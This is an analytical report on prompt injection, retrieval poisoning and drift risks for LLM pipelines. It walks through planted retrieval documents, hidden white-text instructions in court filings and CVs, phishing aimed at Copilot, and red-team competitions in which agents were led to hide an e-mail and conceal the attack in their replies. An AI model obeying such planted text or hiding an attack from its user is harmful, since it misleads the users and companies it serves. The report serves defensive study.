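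Both assistants resisted the obvious tricks. Neither produced the phrase from the film, complied with the signing request or visibly identified itself, and Codex noted that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. But both solved the sixth problem, which was in the hidden text. That text added to their task without clearly deceiving them, since Claude's answer sheet disclosed that the problem was not on the printed page and Codex's did much the same. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

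A quiz consists of instructions, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in the file would leave it blank. An invoice also contains requests from an outsider, such as "Please pay into the account below", and the fictional company built its pipeline to act on them. Whether it should act on this one depends on who sent it and whether that person can speak for the merchant, and the model can't determine either from the text. Training can make a model less likely to follow text that looks like an attack, but a thief can respond by writing text that looks like ordinary business.

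David C's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what can be guaranteed than as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed. Even if a future model separated instructions from data internally, the company would still have to verify who sent the invoice.

### Documents planted for retrieval

Hidden text in an invoice takes effect when the LLM processes that invoice, but a planted document can take effect much later. Suppose that in March the thief e-mails the company a bland note, in the paper merchant's name, with "updated" payment details. The LLM files it under "everything else", and the note goes into the store of past correspondence. In June the real merchant asks the company to check that it has the right account number on file. The retrieval step searches for documents about the merchant's payments and gives the thief's note to the LLM, which treats it as the latest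 information and requests the change. Inspecting the June e-mail would not reveal the attack, because that e-mail is genuine.

In *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI*, Mashabane (2026) interviews a manager at a security vendor, who describes attackers who "park" an instruction in a harmless-looking e-mail until an assistant reads it during an unrelated task. The article gives no case of this happening. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists persistence as a general feature of such attacks, since one planted document can affect many later queries.

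For the attack to work, the search must return the planted text, and the text must then change the answer. If the planted text has no other route to the model, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

If the search returns the altered document for 80% of relevant queries, and it changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack works for 40% of relevant queries.

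Many retrieval systems convert the query and every stored passage into vectors, so that texts about similar things lie close together, and then return the $K$ closest passages. To be retrieved, the thief's note only has to be closer to the query than the passage that would otherwise come $K$th. A large store therefore offers little protection when few of its documents concern the subject of the query. If only four of a company's five million documents concern the paper merchant's bank details and $K$ is five, the thief's note only has to be closer to the query than a document about something else. This is one reason attackers can hope to succeed with a handful of documents.

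An altered document can be retrieved without changing the answer. The search may also return the merchant's contract, which has the correct account number, and the LLM then has to choose between the two. Text that closely matches the query may also do little to sway the model, and adding arguments for a false answer may weaken that match.

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early and influential attack of this kind. The attacker plants passages designed both to be retrieved and to direct the answer. The survey describes several later approaches. Some concentrate on natural-sounding text, which a human reviewer would be less likely to notice, and others optimise retrieval and the effect on the answer together. In others, the attacker uses live feedback from the system to improve the planted text.

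*Divide and Doubt* (2026) tests planted passages in two Wikipedia collections, one of 5.2 million passages and the other of 2.7 million. In its "black-box" condition, the attacker can't see the search system's rankings, scores or internal numbers. The researchers insert the passages, freeze the collection and reuse it against different models and system designs, so the attacker can't tailor the text to each one.

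The study measures retrieval separately from the final answer, as the share of a query's planted passages that appear in the top $K$ results before any defence filters them. For example, if the thief plants five notes and four appear in the top five results, the share is 80%. Only one place is left for a genuine document, so an LLM that follows the majority of its sources would use the thief's notes.

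An operator needs both measurements to know whether the search program or the LLM is stopping an attack. If the search never returned the planted note, a more robust LLM would not have changed the result of that test, and replacing the search program could remove the protection. If the LLM received the note but answered from the contract, the risk may return when the company changes models.

Researchers have made commercial products fail in this way. Bargury's demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot depended on the assistant retrieving the e-mail with false bank details and using it in its answer. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a more playful case, in which the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a message on his website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Copilot repeated the claim. Few other sources would contradict what Riedl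 wrote about himself on his own page, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how well it would work against a well-documented fact.

### Misleading content without an instruction

The thief could also send an ordinary-looking invoice in the merchant's name, with a false account number in the usual place. The LLM extracts the number, finds that it differs from the one on file, treats the difference as a change of bank, and requests an update, as the company's template requires. An LLM that ignored all instructions from outsiders could do the same, because it would be following the company's instructions on the basis of a false account number. The invoice contains no hidden text or commands, so software that looks for them will find nothing wrong.

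Sellers have an everyday reason to write text that makes LLMs recommend their products. In a 2024 paper described in Communications of the ACM, Kumar and Lakkaraju generated strings of text that look like gibberish to a person but alter which products a model recommends. They found the strings by trying many and checking which ones changed the results. Commercial services can be much subtler. Profound, for instance, helps brands improve how chatbots present them, partly by producing articles and social media posts with phrases that steer the models towards a product.

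It is hard to say where this becomes manipulation, because companies have long written web pages to rank well in search engines. Lakkaraju points out that it is often unclear what ought to come first in a chatbot's answer. For CVs, Akdemir and Levy count text as manipulation if the candidate hides it from human readers or if it tries to impose the candidate's preferences on the matching system. That definition works fairly well for hidden text, but a glowing, visible product description could still mislead a pipeline that compares suppliers.

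Attackers may also try to mislead a model with text that is true but irrelevant. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, the security company Sublime Security found phishing e-mails that contained large amounts of harmless text in a font too small to see. One included an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would classify the e-mails as safe because most of their text was harmless. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, saw a few dozen cases in one week but said, "We did not see it work".

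### Tests with scientific problems

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how recent models handle misleading content. It turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, attempted each task with and without a misleading change, such as different units, a false premise, altered data, bad advice about methods or an appeal to authority.

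The researchers counted a task as solved only if the final answer was correct and the reasoning valid. They also measured progress, the share of steps from the change onwards in which the model completed its current subtask and produced what the next step needed. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Where the change was made | Tasks solved | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | 9.4 | 2.2 |
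| Evidence | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Conclusion | 31.5 | 17.5 |

With bad evidence, the models solved far fewer tasks but worked through the steps almost as smoothly as before. The pattern was even clearer when the researchers altered data or statistics. Each of the eight models then lost 34 to 53 points on tasks solved but less than 4 on progress. A false account number could affect the fictional company's pipeline similarly. Every message would reach a queue and every tool call would go through, so an operator watching only for stalled tasks and error messages would see nothing unusual.

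Advice that pointed the models towards an unsuitable method was more harmful. In one analysis, a single piece of such advice reduced the share of tasks solved by about 45 percentage points, and three pieces reduced it by 72. A separate analysis of timing found smaller losses from the same kind of advice, about 31 points when it came early and 37 when it came late, so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain.

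A model that is more accurate on unaltered tasks can still be easier to mislead. In a test of false premises, GPT-5.6 solved 96.4% of the tasks when they were unaltered, and Claude Opus 5 solved 89.1%. Adding a false premise lowered GPT-5.6's accuracy by 31.1 points, to 65.4%, and Claude Opus 5's by 16.9 points, to 72.2%. A company that compared the two only on unaltered documents would have chosen the model that did worse when given a false premise.

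When the researchers inserted false citations, 74% of the resulting failures appeared only after at least two further steps. Of the errors that spread beyond the step where they first appeared, 83% were still present at the end.

These figures don't directly measure the risk from outsiders' documents. Lyu and colleagues designed the changes to be scientifically plausible and did not optimise them against any model, so a determined attacker might do better. But the misleading material came as part of the task, which made relying on it more reasonable than relying on a stranger's attachment. Some losses may also have been unavoidable. If a test changes the only copy of a measurement and then scores the answer against the original data, even a careful scientist could get it wrong. The same applies to an altered invoice if the company has no independent record of the merchant's account.

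### Attempts in court

Several people have hidden instructions to AI systems in documents submitted to courts, but no report shows that the instructions changed a ruling. In May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers 84,200 reais (about $16,000) over white text in a farm worker's petition for overtime and other payments. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*, the text was an instruction to AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content.

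The hidden text may have been aimed at the defendant's software, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge thought the target could be either the defendant's system or the court's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the defendant never responded and the worker won by default, so the hidden text, which failed, was also unnecessary.

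The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they wanted to protect their client from inappropriate uses of AI. Finding hidden text doesn't establish who put it there. Volný's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that the bar association suspended both lawyers, then lifted one suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that the lawyer had touched the electronic file.

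Brazil's Superior Court of Justice opened an investigation the same month into similar attempts on its own AI system, STJ Logos. The court claims that the system's security layers neutralised the attempts (Correio Braziliense, *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte*, 2026). By November, the court had scanned nearly 6 million filings. Software had flagged 116 of them, and staff had confirmed hidden commands in at least 40 (Bonin, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, 2026). That is about one filing in 150,000, although a scan can only count the kinds of hidden text that it looks for.

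In Connecticut, Matthew Elliott represented himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group and hid instructions in tiny white type in his filings, telling any AI system to agree with him. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone at the court noticed unusual white space. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the court does not use AI to review filings, and the judge had denied Elliott's motion after reading a printed copy. The instructions therefore misled no court system, but the judge still withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, on the grounds that the attempt was improper whether or not it worked.

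Elliott called the text an audit. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would find the text, and if it did use AI, the system would encounter the text and reveal its use. In fact a person found it. An AI system could also have read the text and ignored it without any visible sign, so the audit would have been a poor test even for its stated purpose.

The news site 404 Media, which published Koebler's article, tried the filing on ChatGPT. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked, replied that it had noticed and ignored the hidden instructions. This is mildly reassuring, but a model's account of its own reasoning is not strong evidence of what influenced it. A better test would have compared many rulings with and without the hidden text.

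Opposing lawyers may be more exposed to prompt injection than judges. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, notes that solicitors routinely use AI tools to summarise the other side's documents or build chronologies from them. Smith thinks documents that predate a dispute are less dangerous, because the people who wrote them had no reason to include instructions for a reviewer's software. Smith also warns that the two known cases were crude. Somebody noticed odd spacing in one, and software caught the other. A successful instruction that left no trace might never be discovered.

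### Phishing e-mails and CVs

Criminals have begun to write phishing e-mails that target both an employee and the AI assistant that summarises the employee's inbox. In the Barracuda research, an e-mail that looked like internal correspondence carried a password-protected attachment for the employee and a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the employee overlooked the message, the assistant might still present it as urgent. In another example, which is close to the fictional company's problem, an invoice e-mail contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. The employee would then see the request in a summary from a trusted tool instead of in a stranger's e-mail.

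Barracuda did not give the scale of the campaign, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no case in which it worked on an assistant. However, researchers have shown that such attacks can succeed. Permiso Security tested crafted e-mails on three Microsoft Copilot features that process messages, according to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026). Some of the e-mails changed the output, and in one example the assistant searched internal information as the attacker had asked. At other times Copilot ignored or refused the instructions. The Teams version was the most susceptible, so the same e-mail can be harmless in one part of a product and effective in another.

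Smith also describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a single e-mail to make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened the message. Researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Like Permiso's tests, EchoLeak shows that a real product could be misled, but it is not an example of actual data theft.

Akdemir and Levy found hidden instructions in real CVs on Indeed. The instructions were always in very small white type, and many used stock phrases that circulate online. Their experiments misled several models, but these were run offline on a test application and don't show that any applicant gained an interview this way. They note that some applicants may not know the text is there, because a third-party tool could have added it to their CV without permission.

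## How often do manipulated documents succeed against current models?

Reports of real attacks rarely include the number of failed attacks, so success rates come from tests in which people or programs attack a model. In recent tests, a single attempt against the most resistant models succeeds well under 1% of the time. Attackers who try repeatedly succeed more often, and some models on the market are far easier to manipulate.

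### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the broadest picture of human attackers. It describes a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

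The targets were agents, LLMs that work through a task by calling tools. In each scenario, the agent had a harmless task, and the participant wrote part of the content it would process, such as an e-mail, a file or a web page. In one scenario, the agent was checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled part of a marketing e-mail. The participant tried to make the agent mark another e-mail, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary.

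The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Most people see only an agent's final reply, because the log of its actions is too long to check, so they can miss an attack that the reply doesn't mention. In most scenarios, an attempt therefore had to pass two checks. Software verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the injection.

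After duplicates were removed, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its attack success rate was -0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

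These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attempt counted as a success only if the reply also hid the attack. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed the check, so the harmful action must have occurred in roughly 2% of all attempts. The rates of harmful action are more relevant to the fictional company, where the account number changes before anybody reads a reply.

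In other respects the contest favored attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including people with little experience. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and the average is a poor guide to the risk a company would face from that person.

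### Newer models against a fixed list of attacks

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers report the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

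OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in late 2026 as a public record of safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

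| Source of the figure | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| iAfrica, on the tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| iAfrica, on the tracker | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
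| Fakti.bg, on the tracker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| iAfrica, on the tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates of 20.0% and 27.0%, so small differences between rows from different sources mean little. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's, which isn't guaranteed, it would be about 6% on Anthropic's set. That would still be three times the rate for Opus 5, even though OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on and Anthropic tested its own models without additional ones. But no plausible difference in test sets would explain the gap between 2.3% and 94.3%.

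OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for Astra's predecessor. Astra's 0.21% failure rate is not directly comparable to the 0.2% for Opus 5 because the attacks are different. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra's result partly reflects training against the same attacker.

Astra's result doesn't hold across the GPT-6 family either. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87% for Sol, more than ten times Astra's.

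### Attackers who revise their attacks

A fixed list can only contain attacks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic warns in its card that a model may do well on such a list and still be vulnerable to new approaches, and it also reports tests with adaptive attackers. For coding and computer use (operating a program through its screen, mouse and keyboard), the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves through trial and error. For web browsing, the attacks came from professional human testers. With extended reasoning switched on, the results were:

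| Setting | Scenarios and attempts at each | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% (23 scenarios) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the numbers in brackets count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. For coding, some of the improvement may be due to outdated attacks, because Shade's attacks were developed against earlier models before Anthropic used them on the newer ones. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases, so the fall from seven scenarios to one is stronger evidence of improvement, although 14 scenarios is a small sample.

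An earlier result suggests that computer use has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, whose card came out in February 2026. That percentage matches 11 out of 14, so the test was probably the same one.

The ranking of two models can reverse from one setting to another. Mythos 5 was much more resistant than Sonnet 5 against the fixed list, but in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The fictional company's pipeline, which processes e-mails and calls one tool, doesn't quite match any of these settings, so the company would have to run its own test before choosing between the two models.

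Comparing results over time is also risky if the test has changed. In an older browser test with an automated attacker, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8 came from a test with human attackers, who may have been better than the automated one, so the increase doesn't show that the models got worse.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

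The formula for at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, can be compared with real results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, on which one attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time:

| Attempts | Formula with $p$ = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
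| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred. One explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7% (0.63 × 0.075 ≈ 0.047). The predicted rate is then 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, which matches the measurements almost exactly. Real scenarios surely don't fall into two neat groups, but the example shows how extra attempts can be wasted on scenarios where none will work.

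The same holds for any mixture of easy and hard scenarios. If scenario $s$ has a success probability of $p_s$ per attempt, and $\bar p$ is the average over $S$ scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

with equality for $k > 1$ only when every scenario is equally hard. The reason is that each further attempt adds less than the one before, so the extra successes in easy scenarios don't make up for the missing ones in hard scenarios.

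The browser test shows this clustering. Attackers beat Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and in those 11 more than four attempts in ten worked. With ten independent attempts per scenario, they would have beaten it in about 40 if the overall 3.70% success rate had applied equally to every scenario. If changing a supplier's bank details were one of the vulnerable scenarios, the risk of a successful attack could be much higher than 3.70%.

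Attack attempts can also resemble one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. A thousand variations on one attack are much less useful for testing than a thousand different attacks.

Attackers who learn from their failures would succeed more often than the formula predicts, but the competition gives mixed evidence of such learning. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group didn't steadily improve. But successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody found a method that worked and others reused it.

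Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. An attacker whose text fails the first time may therefore succeed by sending it again.

Successes can also cluster across victims. Suppose a thief sends one text to 1,000 companies that use the same model in the same way. A 0.2% success rate suggests an average of two victims per text, but that average could come from one text in 500 that succeeds against all 1,000 companies while the other 499 fail everywhere.

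### From test results to a real mailbox

None of these tests measures how much hostile content a real pipeline receives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes a related point about OpenAI's figures, which are shares of attempts in test environments and not the probability of a breach. If a pipeline processes $N$ messages a month, a share $h$ of them is hostile, and each hostile message succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of successful attacks is

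$$N \times h \times p.$$

This average holds even if the attempts are not independent, but $h$, the share of messages that are hostile, is almost unknown. At the rate confirmed in Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, about one filing in 150,000, the fictional company would receive one hostile message every 15 months. With $p$ at 0.2%, it could then expect a successful attack only once in several centuries. If 1% of its messages were hostile, it could expect a successful attack every five months.

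Those two guesses about $h$ differ by a factor of 1,500. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, which is only about 15 times the rate for Opus 5. The company's exposure may therefore depend more on how many thieves target it than on which of the two models it uses. The share of hostile messages also won't stay constant, because a thief who succeeds once has reason to write again and may tell others.

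The value of $p$ is also uncertain for any particular company. Attackers in test scenarios have information a stranger would lack, such as the wording of the conversation so far, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts in real life raise the risk of detection. But a former employee might know the company's template, and a supplier can send an invoice every month without arousing suspicion.

### Has anyone solved the problem for browser agents?

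The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 once Anthropic switched on auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Human testers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios that Anthropic had kept out of training. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures in auto mode.

The low rates are mostly due to the safeguards, which reduced the rate for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero and the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single success. Without them, Opus 5 fails 3.70% of the time, as The Decoder points out. A company that connects the model to its own software may not have the same protection. In the computer-use test, a different set of safeguards helped less, lowering the rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

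A result of zero also has a margin of error. Successes cluster by scenario, so the 129 scenarios are a better measure of sample size than the 1,290 attempts. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what browser agents meet. Even if they were, a true failure rate of 2.3% of scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about one time in 20. Anthropic's description also does not make clear whether the testers could revise their attacks against auto mode itself.

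Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in its coding tool, Claude Code, and the firm had no successes in 72 scenarios that it ran ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The commissioned result was probably accurate for those 72 scenarios, but they didn't cover Rehberger's approach.

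Attackers also still seem to succeed against products other than Anthropic's. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long business tasks, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in such findings. It also claims to have the only known benchmark with successes against Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but both companies report that Carbon can fail.

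"Nearly solved" therefore fairly describes how Anthropic's browser products handle the attacks its testers tried. It is much too optimistic for browser agents in general, and even more so for a pipeline that can redirect a payment without a person's approval.

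## How does performance decline when data or models change over time?

A pipeline can pass every test in January, including tests by skilled attackers, and still perform worse by December, even if nobody has attacked it and the operator has changed nothing.

### Four kinds of change

Let $x$ be an incoming message and $y$ the correct output for it, such as the name of a queue. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two parts:

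$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, or how often each kind of message arrives. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, or which output is correct for a given message. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) draws this distinction in words and adds causes specific to LLMs: providers release new versions, operators edit their prompts, and the documents available for retrieval change. Any of these can change the output even if the application's code stays the same.

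An LLM pipeline's error rate at time $t$ therefore depends on four things:

$$\text{error}_t = \Pr\left[f_t(x, S_t) \neq y\right], \qquad x \sim P_t(x), \quad y \sim P_t(y \mid x),$$

where $f_t$ is the model with its template and serving software, and $S_t$ is the document store. The paper merchant's late invoice can go astray through any of them:

- Data drift: the merchant's new accounting software puts a status code in place of "overdue", but the correct queue is still payment reminders.
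- Concept drift: the finance director decides that reminders about invoices under dispute should go to the disputes queue. The merchant sends the same e-mail as last year, and last year's correct answer is now wrong.
- An ageing document store: the merchant and the company shorten the payment term from 60 days to 30, but nobody adds the new contract to the store. The LLM retrieves the old contract and treats a 45-day-old invoice as not yet due.
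- Behavioural drift: the provider updates the model, which now sends the same e-mail, under the same template, to a different queue.

The ageing document store overlaps with concept drift because the new contract changes the correct answer. The company can fix the store by replacing a document, but it has to add a sentence to the template to account for the finance director's decision.

Data drift can lower overall accuracy even if the model's accuracy on each type of input stays the same. Suppose an LLM correctly sorts 99% of messages in the familiar layout and 80% of those with status codes. If the share of messages with status codes grows from 2% to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 98.6% to 93.3%. Drift can also raise accuracy if the new messages are easier to sort.

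### A test with a year of real prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied data drift in real user prompts. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million queries from April 2023 to May 2024. The queries came from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum used only the first prompt and response from each of the roughly 479,000 English conversations.

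The study uses 192 settings, each of which pairs the prompts a developer has for training with different prompts the model receives later. The later prompts come from a later period in 64 settings, from a different group of users in 56, and from a different place, such as California instead of Tokyo, in 72. The user groups are defined by when people joined and how heavily they used the service.

Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned (trained further) three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, producing 81 models. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test setting. For tests across time, the oracle's training data extended through the test period. For tests across users and places, its data came from the same group or place as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response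 was better or declared a tie.

| What differed | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The last column is MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when two collections of text are more alike. Random samples of the English prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

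Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with their oracles, not that accuracy fell by 73%. A model could lose that many comparisons while answering almost every prompt acceptably, if the oracle's answers were usually a little better. The judge's criteria also included depth, creativity and level of detail, so some losses may reflect style.

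Time alone had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the model with older training data lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected of an equally good model. The gap tended to grow as the training data got older. When the user group or location differed, the model lost at least 98% of comparisons, again excluding ties.

The study's design explains some of that contrast. On the time axis, the oracle's training prompts came from every period up to the test, so many were as old as those used to train the model it was compared with. On the other two axes, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the matching group or place.

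The measured difference between prompts can't explain the rest. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average across time, yet the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. Repetition may have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, though not on the exact prompts.

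A company that fine-tunes a small model on one office's mail should therefore probably worry more about extending it to another country than about using it unchanged for a year. The result is much weaker evidence about large general models, because Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned each model on at most 10,000 examples, and developers of large models use far more varied data. LENS also measures how much better a matching model would do, not how much a model's own answers deteriorate after deployment. Large models will still encounter drift in the prompts. In a small sample the researchers examined by hand, later prompts were longer and had more formatting requirements.

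### How facts become outdated

An LLM learns facts from its training data, and developers rarely repeat that training. If a tenth of those facts change each year, about 19% will have changed after two years, even though the model is the same. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "stale recall" for an answer that was correct during training but is now wrong, such as the name of a former office-holder. It distinguishes this from confabulation, such as giving the name of someone who never held the office. Stale answers can be harder to catch because old documents appear to confirm them.

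A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of its newest training data, is a poor guide to what it can answer correctly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because developers add data at different stages of training. Models can also give the wrong date for their own cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A plausible explanation is that established guidelines appear far more often in the training data than those issued shortly before the cutoff.

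A model may have encountered both the old and the new answer to a question. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 medical questions whose answers had changed and scored each model once against the outdated answers and once against the latest. Of the models tested, Llama 3.3 favoured the latest answers most strongly, but it scored only 7.4 points higher against them than against the outdated ones.

### What retrieval repairs

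Retrieval can supply facts missing from a model's training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test with 115 questions about law that was newer than the models' training cutoffs. Without retrieval, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 for legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored between 0.08 and 0.11. When the models could retrieve from a curated collection of law, scores on all four measures rose to between 0.78 and 0.88. Web search gave scores between 0.25 and 0.67, so the choice of documents matters as well as access to them.

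An outdated document can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the officially correct answer had reversed. It happened with 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document. When given matching up-to-date documents, four open models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials.

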